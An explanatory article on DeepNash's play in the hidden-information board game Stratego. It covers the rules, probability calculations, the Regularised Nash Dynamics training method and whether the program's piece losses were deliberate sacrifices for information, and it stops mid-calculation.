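# Bluffing and trading pieces for information in DeepNash's Stratego play

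## What does a Stratego player not know, and for how long?

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each player has 40 pieces and cannot see the ranks of the opponent's. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a program called DeepNash to play it. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 preprint published later that year in *Science*, reports that DeepNash bluffed with weak pieces, passed up captures to keep a strong piece secret, and gave up valuable pieces while finding out where the opponent's strongest ones were.

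To understand those descriptions, a reader has to know what each player knew at the time. The reader can calculate much of this in Stratego, because the rules determine what a move or a fight reveals.

### The rules

The board has ten rows of ten squares, with two lakes of four squares each in the middle that no piece may enter. Under the *Stratego Original* rules from the publisher, Jumbo, each player sets up all 40 pieces behind a screen, filling the four nearest rows in any order, with the printed sides facing that player. The two middle rows start empty. Red goes first, and on each turn a player moves one piece or attacks with one.

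Most pieces move one square forwards, backwards or sideways. To attack, a player strikes an adjacent enemy piece and declares the attacker's rank. The opponent must then name and show the defender. The lower-ranked piece leaves the board, or both leave if their ranks are equal. A winning attacker moves into the empty square, while a winning defender stays where it is. Players don't have to attack, even when the capture is certain.

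Ranks run from the Marshal at 10 down to the Spy at 1, and a few pieces have powers that their rank does not convey:

- The Scout (rank 2) may cross any number of empty squares in a straight line, and may attack at the end of the run.
- The Miner (rank 3) removes a Bomb by striking it. Any other piece that strikes a Bomb is lost, and the Bomb stays in place.
- The Spy captures the Marshal if the Spy strikes first. If the Marshal strikes first, the Spy goes.
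- Bombs and the Flag never move.

A player wins by capturing the enemy Flag, or when the opponent has no legal move left. Jumbo's rules don't mention draws, but Strategus' *Stratego game rules*, from a Stratego website, includes the rare draw in which the last movable pieces take each other and neither side can move. A more common deadlock occurs when Bombs wall in both Flags and neither player has a Miner left. In DeepNash's games, play also ends in a draw after 2,000 moves, or after 200 moves without an attack, according to the DeepNash preprint.

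Limits on repetition also affect bluffing. A player may not move a piece back and forth between the same two squares more than three times in a row. The International Stratego Federation also has a rule against endless pursuit, which Gravon's *The more squares rule* sets out for the online platform where DeepNash played humans. A player who keeps chasing an enemy piece may not make a chasing move that recreates an earlier position, with a narrow exception for stepping straight back. The pursuer must therefore eventually attack or break off, and the opponent learns something from either choice.

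### What a move gives away

A piece is unrevealed until the opponent sees its rank in a battle or works it out from a Scout's long move. All 40 enemy pieces start unrevealed. If we treat every arrangement as equally likely, the piece counts give the odds that a given piece has each rank, and those odds change as soon as the piece moves.

| Piece | Rank | Number | Chance before any move | Chance after it moves one square |
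|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 10 | 1 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| General | 9 | 1 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Colonel | 8 | 2 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Major | 7 | 3 | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| Captain | 6 | 4 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lieutenant | 5 | 4 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Sergeant | 4 | 4 | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Miner | 3 | 5 | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| Scout | 2 | 8 | 20.0% | 24.2% |
| Spy | 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Bomb | none | 6 | 15.0% | 0% |
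| Flag | none | 1 | 2.5% | 0% |

The last column follows from the rule that Bombs and the Flag cannot move. When a piece moves, the opponent can rule out seven of the 40 pieces, so the probability that it is the Marshal rises from 1/40 to 1/33, and the probability that it is a Scout becomes 8/33. The Marshal's probability barely changes, and the opponent has mainly learned that the piece is not a Bomb.

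Each move also changes the odds for the pieces that have not moved. Suppose 20 enemy pieces have moved and no battle has taken place. All six Bombs and the Flag must be among the other 20, so each of those is a Bomb with probability 6/20, twice the probability at the start. (The formula for unmoved pieces in the DeepNash preprint is only approximate once others have moved.) Deductions like this make up the public information, which is what both players can work out about each piece's possible identity from the rules and the moves so far. Because this information is public, a player can also work out what the opponent can rule out about the player's own pieces. A bluffer needs to know this because a piece can only pass for something it could still be.

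A Scout that moves more than one square reveals itself at once, because no other piece can do so. This also changes the odds for the opponent's other pieces. With one Scout revealed, any other enemy piece that has moved a single square is a Scout with probability 7/32 and the Marshal with probability 1/32. Jumbo's rulebook notes that the long move gives the Scout away and suggests that a player may sometimes do better to advance it one square and keep its identity secret.

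Battles reveal far more, and they reveal it to both players. Suppose a Colonel attacks a piece that has never moved. Of the 40 pieces the target could be, 30 lose to the Colonel, two are Colonels, which would remove both pieces, and eight beat it (the Marshal, the General and the six Bombs). The attack therefore has a 75% chance of a capture and a 20% chance of losing the Colonel without taking a piece in return. If the target has already moved, it cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and the chance of a capture rises to 29 in 33, or 88%. A Marshal attacking a piece that has moved cannot lose, and the worst outcome is an exchange of Marshals. But the winner of any battle stays on the board with its rank exposed, so even a capture that carried no risk gives the opponent information. If the winner is the Marshal, the opponent learns where to send the Spy.

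None of these numbers accounts for the opponent's choices. Stratego has no dice or shuffled deck, and the opponent decides where each enemy piece starts. The chance of finding the Marshal averages 1/40 across the 40 starting squares whatever the opponent's habits are, but it can be quite different on any particular square. Jumbo advises beginners to surround the Flag with Bombs, place other Bombs farther away as decoys, put Scouts in the front line and keep a few Miners at the back. Against someone who follows this advice, a front-row piece that moves forward early is a Scout more often than 8 times in 33.

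A player can draw the same kind of inference from an opponent's habits of movement. Suppose an opponent moves an unidentified piece one square forward when the squares ahead are free, and that this opponent would have moved a Scout farther half the time. Each Scout is then half as likely as any other movable piece to have made that move, so the eight Scouts count as four against the 25 others. The chance that the piece is a Scout falls from 8/33 to 4/29, about 14%, and the chance that it is the Marshal rises slightly to 1/29. An opponent who expects this reasoning can defeat it by moving Scouts one square at a time. Both players can rely on what follows from the rules, but any further inference depends on guessing how the other player reasons.

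### How much is hidden, and how long it stays hidden

The number of ways to deploy one army is the number of orderings of 40 pieces, divided by the orderings that merely swap identical ones:

40! / (2! × 3! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 5! × 8! × 6!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33

One army can be set up in over 10^33 ways, and both armies together in the square of that number, about 2 × 10^66. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* mistakenly gives 10^66 as the number "for each player". In their article for general readers, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) give 10^66 as the number of starting configurations, which is correct for the whole board. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a later and stronger Stratego program called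 Ataraxos, counts "over 10^33" piece configurations, which matches a single army.

A Stratego player knows their own army but not which of 1.4 × 10^33 possible arrangements the opponent has chosen. Identifying the right one would take about 110 yes-or-no questions. In Texas hold'em poker, a player's two private cards have 1,326 possible combinations, so eleven questions are enough.

The uncertainty shrinks unevenly as the game goes on. Late in a game, the opponent might have five unrevealed pieces left, which the player knows from keeping count are the Marshal, the Spy, a Miner, a Bomb and the Flag. There are 120 ways to assign those identities to the five pieces, or 36 if two of the pieces have moved. A person can reason through 36 cases, but the question that decides the game, whether the approaching piece is the Marshal or the Spy, may be as open as it was on the first move. A piece that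 never fights and never moves more than one square at a time can stay unrevealed until someone captures a Flag.

The usual figure for the average length of a Stratego game is 381 moves, which seems to go back to Sander Arts's 2010 Maastricht thesis, *Competitive Play in Stratego*. Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* compares more than 380 moves in Stratego with about 40 in chess, but a chess "move" conventionally covers a turn by each side. Counted the same way, Stratego has around 190 turns per player against 40 in chess, so a game is nearly five times as long rather than nearly ten. Perolat and colleagues write of "often hundreds of moves", but their table gives about 1,000 turns, more than twice the usual average. The lower figure is the safer one to use. The game tree, which covers every course a game could take, has a size of around 10^535, against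 10^360 for Go.

In chess nothing on the board is hidden, so players have no secrets to protect and no reason to trade pieces for information. In poker the dealer shuffles and redeals after every hand, so a hidden card can mislead an opponent for only a few rounds of betting. A Stratego player who conceals the Marshal on move 20 may still benefit from that secret at move 300.

### What it means to play such a game well

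Stratego is a game of imperfect information, meaning that one player knows something relevant that the other does not. It is also a zero-sum game, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the two players' scores always add up to zero.

In a much smaller game, Blue hides a Flag in the left or right corner, and Red has time to raid only one. If Blue always chooses the left, Red will eventually notice and win every time. Blue can do better with a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. If Blue chooses by tossing a fair coin, Red wins half the games on average, whatever Red does. If Red also tosses a coin, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash.

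Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is the amount a perfectly adapted opponent could win against the strategy if it stayed fixed. If Blue hides the Flag on the left 60% of the time, a Red who always goes left wins by 60 games to 40, or 0.2 points a game on the scale from −1 to +1. Blue would lose a full point a game by always hiding the Flag on the left, and would average zero by tossing a coin. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for full Stratego, because that would require finding the perfect counter-strategy in a tree of 10^535 branches.

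Perolat and colleagues favor equilibrium play because a perfectly unexploitable player would win at least 50% of games, and would drop as low as 50% only against an equally perfect opponent. The first claim is right, provided that draws count as half a win and the players take turns going first. The second is too strong as a general statement. The coin-tossing Blue scores exactly 50% even against a Red who always goes left, because an equilibrium strategy isn't designed to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. It gains from a mistake only when the mistake is bad against that strategy anyway. Stratego players can make many such mistakes, such as marching a General into a known Bomb, so a near-equilibrium player should beat most people comfortably, although the theory guarantees only that an equilibrium player will do no worse than even on average.

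Hidden information also changes what makes a move good. Sokota and colleagues observe that in chess or Go, the right move is the one that leads to the position with the highest value. In a game like Stratego, a move's worth also depends on the player's whole strategy, including what they would have done with other pieces. When an unrevealed Scout chases a Colonel, the threat is only as convincing as the chance that this player would have chased with a Marshal or a General.

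Programs represent that way of playing as a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each move in a given situation. DeepNash's neural network produces both a policy and a value, which is an estimate of the final result on the scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Ignoring draws, a value of 0 means an estimated 50% chance of winning, and +0.5 means an estimated 75% chance. DeepNash learned both through self-play, playing only against itself and learning from the results. It had no human games to imitate, and the only habits it could detect during training were its own.

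## How did DeepNash learn that an early loss can pay off late?

DeepNash started from random play and improved by playing complete games against itself. After each batch of games, the training program adjusted a neural network to favor choices that had led to wins. The network would keep giving up a piece early only if games with that move ended well often enough. The training also had to link the final result to a decision that contributed to it hundreds of moves earlier.

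### One network with four outputs

A single network plays both sides, with the board turned around for Blue. Its input is a stack of 82 10-by-10 grids. They hold the player's own pieces, the odds of each piece's type in both armies given the public information, the last 40 moves, and how close the game is to an automatic draw. Because the odds cover the player's own army too, the input includes what the opponent can already rule out about the player's pieces.

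Convolutional layers, which combine information from neighboring squares, process the grids. Four smaller parts of the network, called heads, then produce the outputs that *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes:

- The deployment head places the 40 pieces one at a time before play begins, in a fixed order that starts with the Flag, the six Bombs and the Marshal. For each piece it gives a probability for every free square.
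- The piece-selection head gives the probability of moving each piece that can move.
- The destination head gives the probability of each square that the selected piece can reach, including squares where it would attack.
- The value head estimates the final result. Training uses the estimate to judge whether a game turned out better or worse than expected.

The program picks its deployment and moves at random according to these probabilities. Each move takes two decisions, one for the piece and one for the destination, so a game of average length (381 moves) involves 762 decisions in addition to the 80 placements.

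The strongest chess and Go programs search before they move by simulating many possible continuations. DeepMind's team left search out of the training because searching with hidden information requires estimates of the opponent's private pieces, and Stratego has far too many possible arrangements for that. DeepNash learned model-free and ran its network once for each decision, although the team later added some checks for real matches, including a look two steps ahead. Looking two steps ahead cannot show that losing a Major will lead to an advantage 200 moves later, so that judgment has to be in the network's weights already.

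### Why plain self-play goes in circles

The simplest way to train such a network is to raise the probability of whichever moves have been working and then play again. This can work well in chess or Go, but hidden information makes it unstable, as in the game of matching pennies.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins a point if the coins match, and Player 2 wins a point if they differ. As in the game with the hidden Flag, at the equilibrium both players choose each option half the time. Suppose instead that both show heads 60% of the time. Player 1 does better with heads and shows it more often, while Player 2 shifts towards tails. Once Player 2 shows tails more than half the time, Player 1 does better with tails and shifts towards it. Player 2 then has a reason to return to heads, and the cycle repeats.

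DeepNash's method builds on a learning rule from evolutionary game theory called the replicator dynamics:

rate of change of π(a) = π(a) × [Q(a) − average Q]

Here π(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and Q(a) is the action's expected payoff against the opponent's current policy. The average weights each action's Q by its probability. An action's probability rises when its Q is above this average and falls when it is below.

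In matching pennies, this rule keeps the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) constant, where p and q are the two players' probabilities of playing heads. The product is 0.0576 when both players start at 60% and 0.0625 at the equilibrium, so the players can circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, proved that the same thing happens in a broad class of games with hidden information and many turns, provided the equilibrium gives every action some positive probability. The policy keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. In Stratego, for example, a program might bluff too often with Scouts until its own copy learns to attack the bluffing pieces. The bluffs would then stop working and become rare, and the attacks would become reckless enough for bluffing to work again.

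The average of all the policies during training does approach an equilibrium. But averaging is awkward with neural networks, because averaging the weights of a thousand networks doesn't average the way they play, and storing all thousand takes a lot of memory. DeepMind's researchers wanted the latest policy itself to converge.

### Regularised Nash Dynamics

Their method, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), changes the game slightly so that it has a stable resting point, lets the players learn their way to that point, and then changes the game again. It starts by picking a reference policy, π_ref, and altering each player's reward:

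new reward = game reward − η log[π(a) / π_ref(a)] + η log[π_opp(b) / π_opp,ref(b)]

The player has chosen action a, and the opponent has chosen b. The first logarithm penalizes the player for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does. The second adds the opponent's penalty to the player's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum. η sets the strength of the penalty, and DeepNash used 0.2. If the reference policy makes a move 10% of the time and the current policy makes it 40% of the time, each use of the move lowers the player's reward by 0.2 × log 4, or about 0.28, where a win is worth 1. A move that the current policy makes a quarter as often as the reference policy raises the reward by the same amount.

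The players then follow the replicator dynamics in this altered game. There is now a single resting point, and the policies' distance from it, H, shrinks at a guaranteed rate:

rate of change of H ≤ −ηH

H is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With η = 0.2, H at least halves every 3.5 units of learning time. A larger η makes the players settle faster, but at a point closer to the reference policy and usually farther from the equilibrium of the real game. R-NaD deals with this by making that point the new reference policy and repeating the process.

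The DeepNash preprint illustrates the method with the game of matching pennies, starting from a reference policy in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. The table gives the preprint's figures for the first round, and those for the next two rounds come from solving the same equations again.

| Stage | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
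| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% |

Player 1 shows heads 89.6% of the time, even though Player 1 wins by matching and Player 2 now shows tails about 74% of the time. Tails would earn Player 1 an average of 0.47 points in the game. But the reference policy shows tails only once in a thousand plays, so choosing it carries a penalty of 0.93, for a total of about −0.45. Heads loses an average of 0.47 in the game and receives a bonus of 0.02, which also comes to about −0.45. The two options are equal, so Player 1 has no reason to change. In the next round, the reference policy shows tails 10.4% of the time, so the penalty for tails is far smaller and both players end up much closer to the equilibrium.

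DeepNash applies the same steps to a network. Its policy update, Neural Replicator Dynamics, adjusts the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The program can't wait for an exact resting point, so it changes the reference policy on a schedule, after every 10,000 training steps in the early stages and every 100,000 later on. During the first half of each stage, it blends from the old penalty into the new one. On this schedule, the full run of 7.21 million steps covers 163 stages. (The published settings also list stages of 35,000 steps after the 165th, which a run of that length would not reach.)

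As a side effect, the penalty probably helped DeepNash discover sacrifices. Giving up a piece to find the enemy Marshal is worthless to a beginner that can't use the information, so early in training such moves would look bad and become rare. Under R-NaD, a move that falls to a tenth of its reference probability earns a bonus of 0.46 each time the network tries it. The update also stops pushing any move's raw score beyond +2 or −2, and a move at the top of that range is about 55 times as likely as one at the bottom. Rare moves therefore keep appearing in the training games, and the network can reassess them once it plays well enough to benefit.

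Ataraxos, the program trained by Sokota and colleagues, also uses a penalty to keep its play varied. When they weakened the penalty too fast during training, the program improved quickly at first. The variety then collapsed, and the network lost much of its capacity to learn more and often became easy to exploit.

### What counted as a loss

DeepNash appears to earn no points for captures, though the preprint never states the game's reward outright and its formulas allow a reward on every turn. The evidence is a published position with a value of 0.403, which the team reads as an expected win rate of around 70%. On a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, 0.403 means 70.2%. If captures earned points, the value would also include the points still to come, and the two figures would not match so closely.

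The team lists reward-shaping, the practice of adding points for intermediate achievements, among the "helpful tricks" that lack theoretical foundations. So DeepNash's reward was almost certainly +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for captures.

Under that reward, losing a Colonel on move 30 doesn't change DeepNash's score at the time. The only reward before the end of the game is the R-NaD penalty, which doesn't depend on material. DeepNash therefore never had to accept a lower score now for a higher one later. It had to learn from results alone that a Colonel is usually worth keeping and that information is sometimes worth more.

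### How the final result reaches an early move

After a self-play game ends, the training program works backwards from the last decision and gives each position a target, which is what the value head should have predicted there. If the game came from exactly the policy under training, the rule is simple:

target at decision t = reward at t + target at decision t + 1

The game gives no rewards until the end. Leaving aside the R-NaD penalties, every position the winner faced therefore gets a target of +1, and every position the loser faced gets −1. The winner's placement of the Marshal, the eighth decision in its deployment, gets the same target as the move that captures the Flag.

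Many reinforcement learning methods look only a few steps ahead and use the network's own estimate for the rest, which is called bootstrapping. This saves memory and reduces noise. But if the network undervalues information, it will rate the position after a sacrifice too low, and a method that relies on that rating will count the sacrifice as a mistake before the payoff arrives. The DeepNash preprint describes its targets as computed "without any bootstrapping". To make this possible, the team stored complete games and processed each one in chunks from the end to the beginning.

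The published formulas also contain no discount factor, which would shrink rewards the further away they are. Each Stratego move takes two steps, so a discount of 0.99 per step would cut a payoff 200 moves away to less than 2% of its value.

A discount can also change which plan looks best. Suppose one plan wins 70% of the time after 100 steps and another wins 90% of the time after 200 steps. Without a discount, they are worth 0.4 and 0.8. With a discount of 0.99 per step, they are worth 0.15 and 0.11, so the learner would choose the weaker plan because it finishes sooner.

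The claim about bootstrapping needs a qualification, because the games in a training batch don't come from exactly the policy that the targets describe. Separate processes generate the games, and the formulas evaluate them using a slowly updated copy of the network. To correct for the difference, the method compares how likely the two policies were to make the choices in the game. It turns the ratio into a weight w, capped at 1:

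target at t = (1 − w) × network's own estimate + w × (reward at t + target at t + 1)

When w is 1, the network's estimate drops out. If w were 0.99 at each of a player's decisions, the direct influence of the final result would fall to 13% after 200 decisions, as with the discount. The other 87% would come from the network's estimates of positions along the way. Those estimates are also trained on final results, so the information would still reach the early moves, but less directly. The preprint doesn't report how far apart the policies were, so outsiders can't tell how much of the final result reached the opening moves directly. Full-game targets may not be essential. Sokota and colleagues used the final result to train Ataraxos's deployments, but for its moves they used targets that blend later results with the network's estimates.

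The targets then change the policy. Suppose the value head rates a position at 0, and the network gives up a Major there in 20% of games. If those games end with an average result of +0.05, the move has done better than expected, so its probability goes up. This calculation doesn't count the lost Major. The value head also learns to give higher ratings to positions that follow such exchanges.

The method also divides the evidence from each move by the probability of choosing it, so a move with a 2% chance counts 50 times when it is played. This makes up for the move's rarity on average, but a single lucky or unlucky game can change the estimate a lot.

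### Why it took billions of games

Each game gives one result for hundreds of decisions. If DeepNash blundered but still won, the blunder gets the same training target as the move that rescued the game. Averaging over many games is the only way training can separate the good moves from the bad ones.

Suppose a sacrifice raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, which moves the average result from 0 to 0.02. Individual results are nearly always +1 or −1, so the noise is about 50 times as large as the effect. It would take about 20,000 games with the sacrifice and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. A sacrifice worth half as much would require four times as many games.

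No Stratego position after the first few moves is likely to occur 40,000 times, so the network has to pool evidence from similar positions, and it may pool the wrong ones. The evidence also goes out of date. The opponent is a copy of the same network, so a sacrifice that worked against an earlier version may fail against a later one.

DeepNash trained for 7.21 million steps, each using 768 complete games, for a total of about 5.5 billion games. Sokota and colleagues estimate that these games supplied between 5 and 10 trillion training examples. If each example is a single decision, there were between 900 and 1,800 decisions for each game result.

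The team used 1,024 of Google's TPU machines, of which 768 updated the network and 256 played the games. According to Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash's corresponding author recalled that training took two to three months. For 5.5 billion games, that implies roughly 700 to 1,000 games a second. Sokota and colleagues estimate that such a run would cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025 prices. Ataraxos later needed only about a thirtieth as many games, so DeepNash's total reflects its method as well as the difficulty of Stratego.

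### Did the training reach an equilibrium?

The DeepNash preprint claims that the program converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by switching strategy while the other doesn't. The smaller ε is, the stronger the claim, but the preprint gives no value for it. In a game scored from −1 to +1, a player can't gain more than 2 points by switching, so any pair of strategies is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 2.

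Finding ε would require measuring DeepNash's exploitability, which is infeasible in full Stratego. The preprint's evidence for convergence is that DeepNash beat other programs and most of its human opponents. These wins show that it is strong against those players, but a perfectly adapted opponent might still find a large weakness.

The mathematical guarantee doesn't answer the question either. The 2020 proof by Perolat and colleagues treats learning as a smooth, continuous process with exact payoffs. To show that learning reaches the original game's equilibrium, the proof also assumes that every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability. They conjectured that the result holds more widely but could not prove it.

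That assumption almost certainly fails in Stratego. A good player should never move a General into a known Bomb, and the DeepNash preprint presumes that an exact equilibrium strategy would give such blunders zero probability.

These blunders were also a practical problem, because a patient opponent can shuffle pieces back and forth until DeepNash makes one. The function that turns the network's scores into probabilities gives every legal move some chance of being played. If the chance of a serious blunder is one in a thousand on each move, the chance of at least one in 300 moves is 26%. The team therefore fine-tuned the network with a version of the policy that drops moves with probabilities below 3% and rounds the rest to multiples of 1/32. This was a sensible fix, but the convergence proof doesn't cover it.

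Researchers can measure exploitability exactly in smaller games. Perolat and colleagues tested their regularization methods in four of them, the largest with 24,576 information states (distinct situations as a player sees them). In Leduc poker, a simplified poker game with 936 information states, their best network could still lose an average of about 0.05 per game to a perfect opponent, slightly less than the 0.06 for an earlier method, neural fictitious self-play. The best result came from gradually weakening the penalty, but they warned that learning might diverge if it became too weak.

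Theory for methods of this kind has advanced since DeepNash. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (2024), Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar wrote that it was still unknown whether policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward better results, could keep their practical advantages and also have guarantees in games with hidden information. They proved that the best policy one such method finds during training gets close to a regularized equilibrium, which is an equilibrium of a game with an added penalty, like the resting points in R-NaD. This guarantee is weaker than convergence of the final policy.

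Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of R-NaD against simpler methods in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. The games were a version of Liar's Dice and four nine-cell versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves.

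The researchers compared R-NaD with three methods built on older game-theoretic algorithms and three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including the widely used PPO. For each method and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings three times each, then ran the best five combinations ten more times from fresh starting points, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

R-NaD sometimes came close to the general-purpose methods or matched them, but it was usually more exploitable and did not beat them in direct matches. Earlier researchers may have dismissed these simpler methods because of their settings. The methods worked best with a bonus for varied play of between 0.05 and 0.2, but popular software libraries set it at 0.01 or less. The results suggest that strong regularization matters more than R-NaD's way of applying it. Ataraxos is consistent with this, since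 its move training penalizes departures from a fixed random policy and weakens the penalty over time, without staged references.

Rudolph and colleagues say that they have not established their hypothesis. They expected the simpler methods to win, and one of them, Sokota, had helped invent one of those methods, so they published all their tuning runs for others to check. They also acknowledge that R-NaD might do better with other settings or longer training. Their 10 million steps were less than a five-hundred-thousandth of DeepNash's experience. A game on nine cells also ends far too soon to test whether a method can connect a sacrifice with a payoff hundreds of moves later.

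Their work gives a reason to doubt that DeepNash was close to an equilibrium. While checking their software, they trained one of the general-purpose methods on two of the nine-cell games. They measured an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in one and 0.20, or 60 losses to 40 wins, in the other. Stratego is vastly larger, and although DeepNash trained for much longer, nobody has shown that it was less exploitable.

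Learning to play a long game with hidden information doesn't seem to require R-NaD. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, an online strategy game that combines hidden information with long-term planning. They used plain policy-gradient self-play and based the reward only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two best human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

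## Did DeepNash sacrifice pieces for information?

DeepNash's training could have produced a player that gives up pieces to find its opponent's strongest ones. DeepMind's main evidence that it did is one position from early in a game against a human.

DeepNash, playing Blue, had lost a Major and a Colonel, while its opponent still had every piece ranked 7 or above. But the opponent had revealed its Marshal, its General, one Colonel and two Majors. It had not seen the rank of any of DeepNash's remaining pieces, and only two of those had moved. DeepNash's value head rated this position at 0.403, or about a 70% chance of winning, and DeepNash won the game.

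The position is good evidence that the network rates having information highly. It is much weaker evidence that DeepNash attacked to get that information, because the snapshot was taken after the losses and doesn't show the decisions that led to them.

### "Lost" or "sacrificed"

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes DeepNash as having "lost" the two pieces and being behind in material but ahead in information. The paper includes a caveat about using human-like terms for the program's behavior.

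Five months later, in their article for general readers, Perolat and colleagues wrote that DeepNash "sacrificed" the Major and the Colonel, among other pieces, and "as a result was able to locate" the opponent's strongest pieces. They return to "lost" in the next paragraph. "Sacrificed" implies that DeepNash gave the pieces up to gain information, whereas a player can lose a piece through a mistake, bad luck or an opponent's good move.

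Press accounts varied. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) explained that a player with fewer pieces can be ahead by knowing more, and did not mention sacrifices. Popular Science also stayed close to the preprint and described trade-offs between taking material and keeping pieces hidden. A blog post from Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning researchers, gave "trading units for information" as an example of what DeepNash had learned, presenting the trade as a general skill.

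### What the rules imply about the losses

We can infer part of what happened before the snapshot from the rules. A battle reveals at most one enemy piece, and DeepNash could hardly have identified a Marshal by elimination so early in the game. Each of the five strong pieces it had located must therefore have fought, and each must have won, because all five were still on the board. DeepNash had lost at least five pieces to them, the most valuable being the Major and the Colonel.

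The Major and the Colonel can have exposed at most two of the five pieces. A Colonel loses only to a Marshal, a General or a Bomb, and a Major loses only to one of those or a Colonel. Neither can have been traded for a piece of equal rank, because the opponent had lost nothing ranked 7 or above. Lower-ranked pieces must therefore have exposed both enemy Majors and at least one of the others.

This makes a deliberate sacrifice of the Colonel less plausible. Any piece that fights the Marshal exposes it, so DeepNash could have used a Scout, which is far less valuable. Attacking with a Colonel makes sense when it has a good chance of winning. Based on piece counts alone, a Colonel that attacks an unrevealed piece that has moved captures it 88% of the time and loses outright 6% of the time. For a Major, the figures are 79% and 12%. Two failed attacks of this kind would have left DeepNash with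 the same losses and the same information.

DeepNash may not have been the attacker. If the opponent's Marshal had attacked the Colonel, DeepNash would have lost the same piece and learned the same rank without choosing the battle. DeepMind's article links to videos of four complete games against human experts, but it doesn't identify the game the position came from. A full record of that game would show who attacked, but not why.

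### What the information was worth

Knowing where the strongest enemy pieces are makes it safer to attack the others. The published descriptions mention no losses above the Colonel, so DeepNash presumably still had its Marshal and General. With the enemy Marshal and General located, its own General could attack any other piece that had moved and not risk losing. Its remaining Colonel could do the same, at worst being exchanged for the one enemy Colonel still unrevealed. A Major would lose only to that Colonel. If the opponent's 28 other movable pieces were all still unrevealed, the Major's chance of losing had fallen from 12% to under 4%.

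The opponent had no such safety. If DeepNash had lost exactly five pieces, none of them a Bomb, it would have had 35 left. Of those, 33 had never moved, and six of the 33 were Bombs. An opposing piece other than a Miner would have had an 18% chance of being lost to a Bomb when it attacked one of the 33, before counting the risk from DeepNash's hidden Marshal and General. DeepNash's Spy, if still on the board, could also have captured the opponent's Marshal by attacking it.

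Earlier Stratego programs assigned points to each rank, and their scales give a rough idea of how much this information had to be worth. One scale comes from Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who wrote the program Invincible for his 2007 thesis at Delft University of Technology and later co-authored the DeepNash preprint. *Starting points for improvement in Stratego programming* (Wolf, 2018) compares de Boer's scale with several others, including the one in Arts's 2010 thesis. It also calculates a new scale from the material that each rank won in about a million battles from some 29,000 games on Gravon.

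The Marshal is worth 100 on every scale in the table. The last column shows the combined value of the Major and Colonel that DeepNash lost, divided by the total value of the five enemy pieces it had located.

| Scale | Scout | Major | Colonel | Major and Colonel together | Loss as a share of the five located pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Boer | 6 | 41 | 59 | 100 | 31% |
| Arts | 7.5 | 19 | 25 | 44 | 21% |
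| Wolf | 33 | 61 | 77 | 138 | 35% |

On de Boer's scale, DeepNash had lost the equivalent of a Marshal. If the two armies were otherwise equal, its advantage in information had to be worth 31% of the five pieces' value to restore the balance, and more to make DeepNash the favorite. Part of that advantage came from keeping its own army hidden. These figures are rough because Wolf left out many of the adjustments in the original scales. De Boer, for example, raised the value of a rank as fewer pieces of it remained.

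The value of 0.403 is an imperfect measure of what the information was worth because it reflects everything about the position, including where the pieces stand and any lower-ranked pieces the opponent had lost. A better test would give the network the same board with the five enemy ranks hidden again. If the value fell to, say, −0.20, the difference of about 0.60 would be the network's estimate of what knowing those ranks was worth. A similar test could reveal DeepNash's own pieces to measure the value of keeping them hidden.

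DeepNash trained by playing itself, so the 70% is also an estimate of its chance against a copy of itself. Its win over the human adds little support for that number, because DeepNash won most of its games against people, and even a player with a 40% chance would often win. Still, a value based on material alone would have been negative, and the information DeepNash gained is the most obvious reason that its value was well above zero.

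### When a piece is worth spending

A small example shows when it is worth giving up a piece for information. Suppose Blue faces two unrevealed enemy pieces and knows that one is the Marshal and the other is a Captain, but not which is which. A Scout is worth 1 point, a Captain 3, and Blue's General 8.

If the General attacks one of them blindly, half the time it wins 3 and half the time it loses 8:

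½ × 3 − ½ × 8 = −2.5

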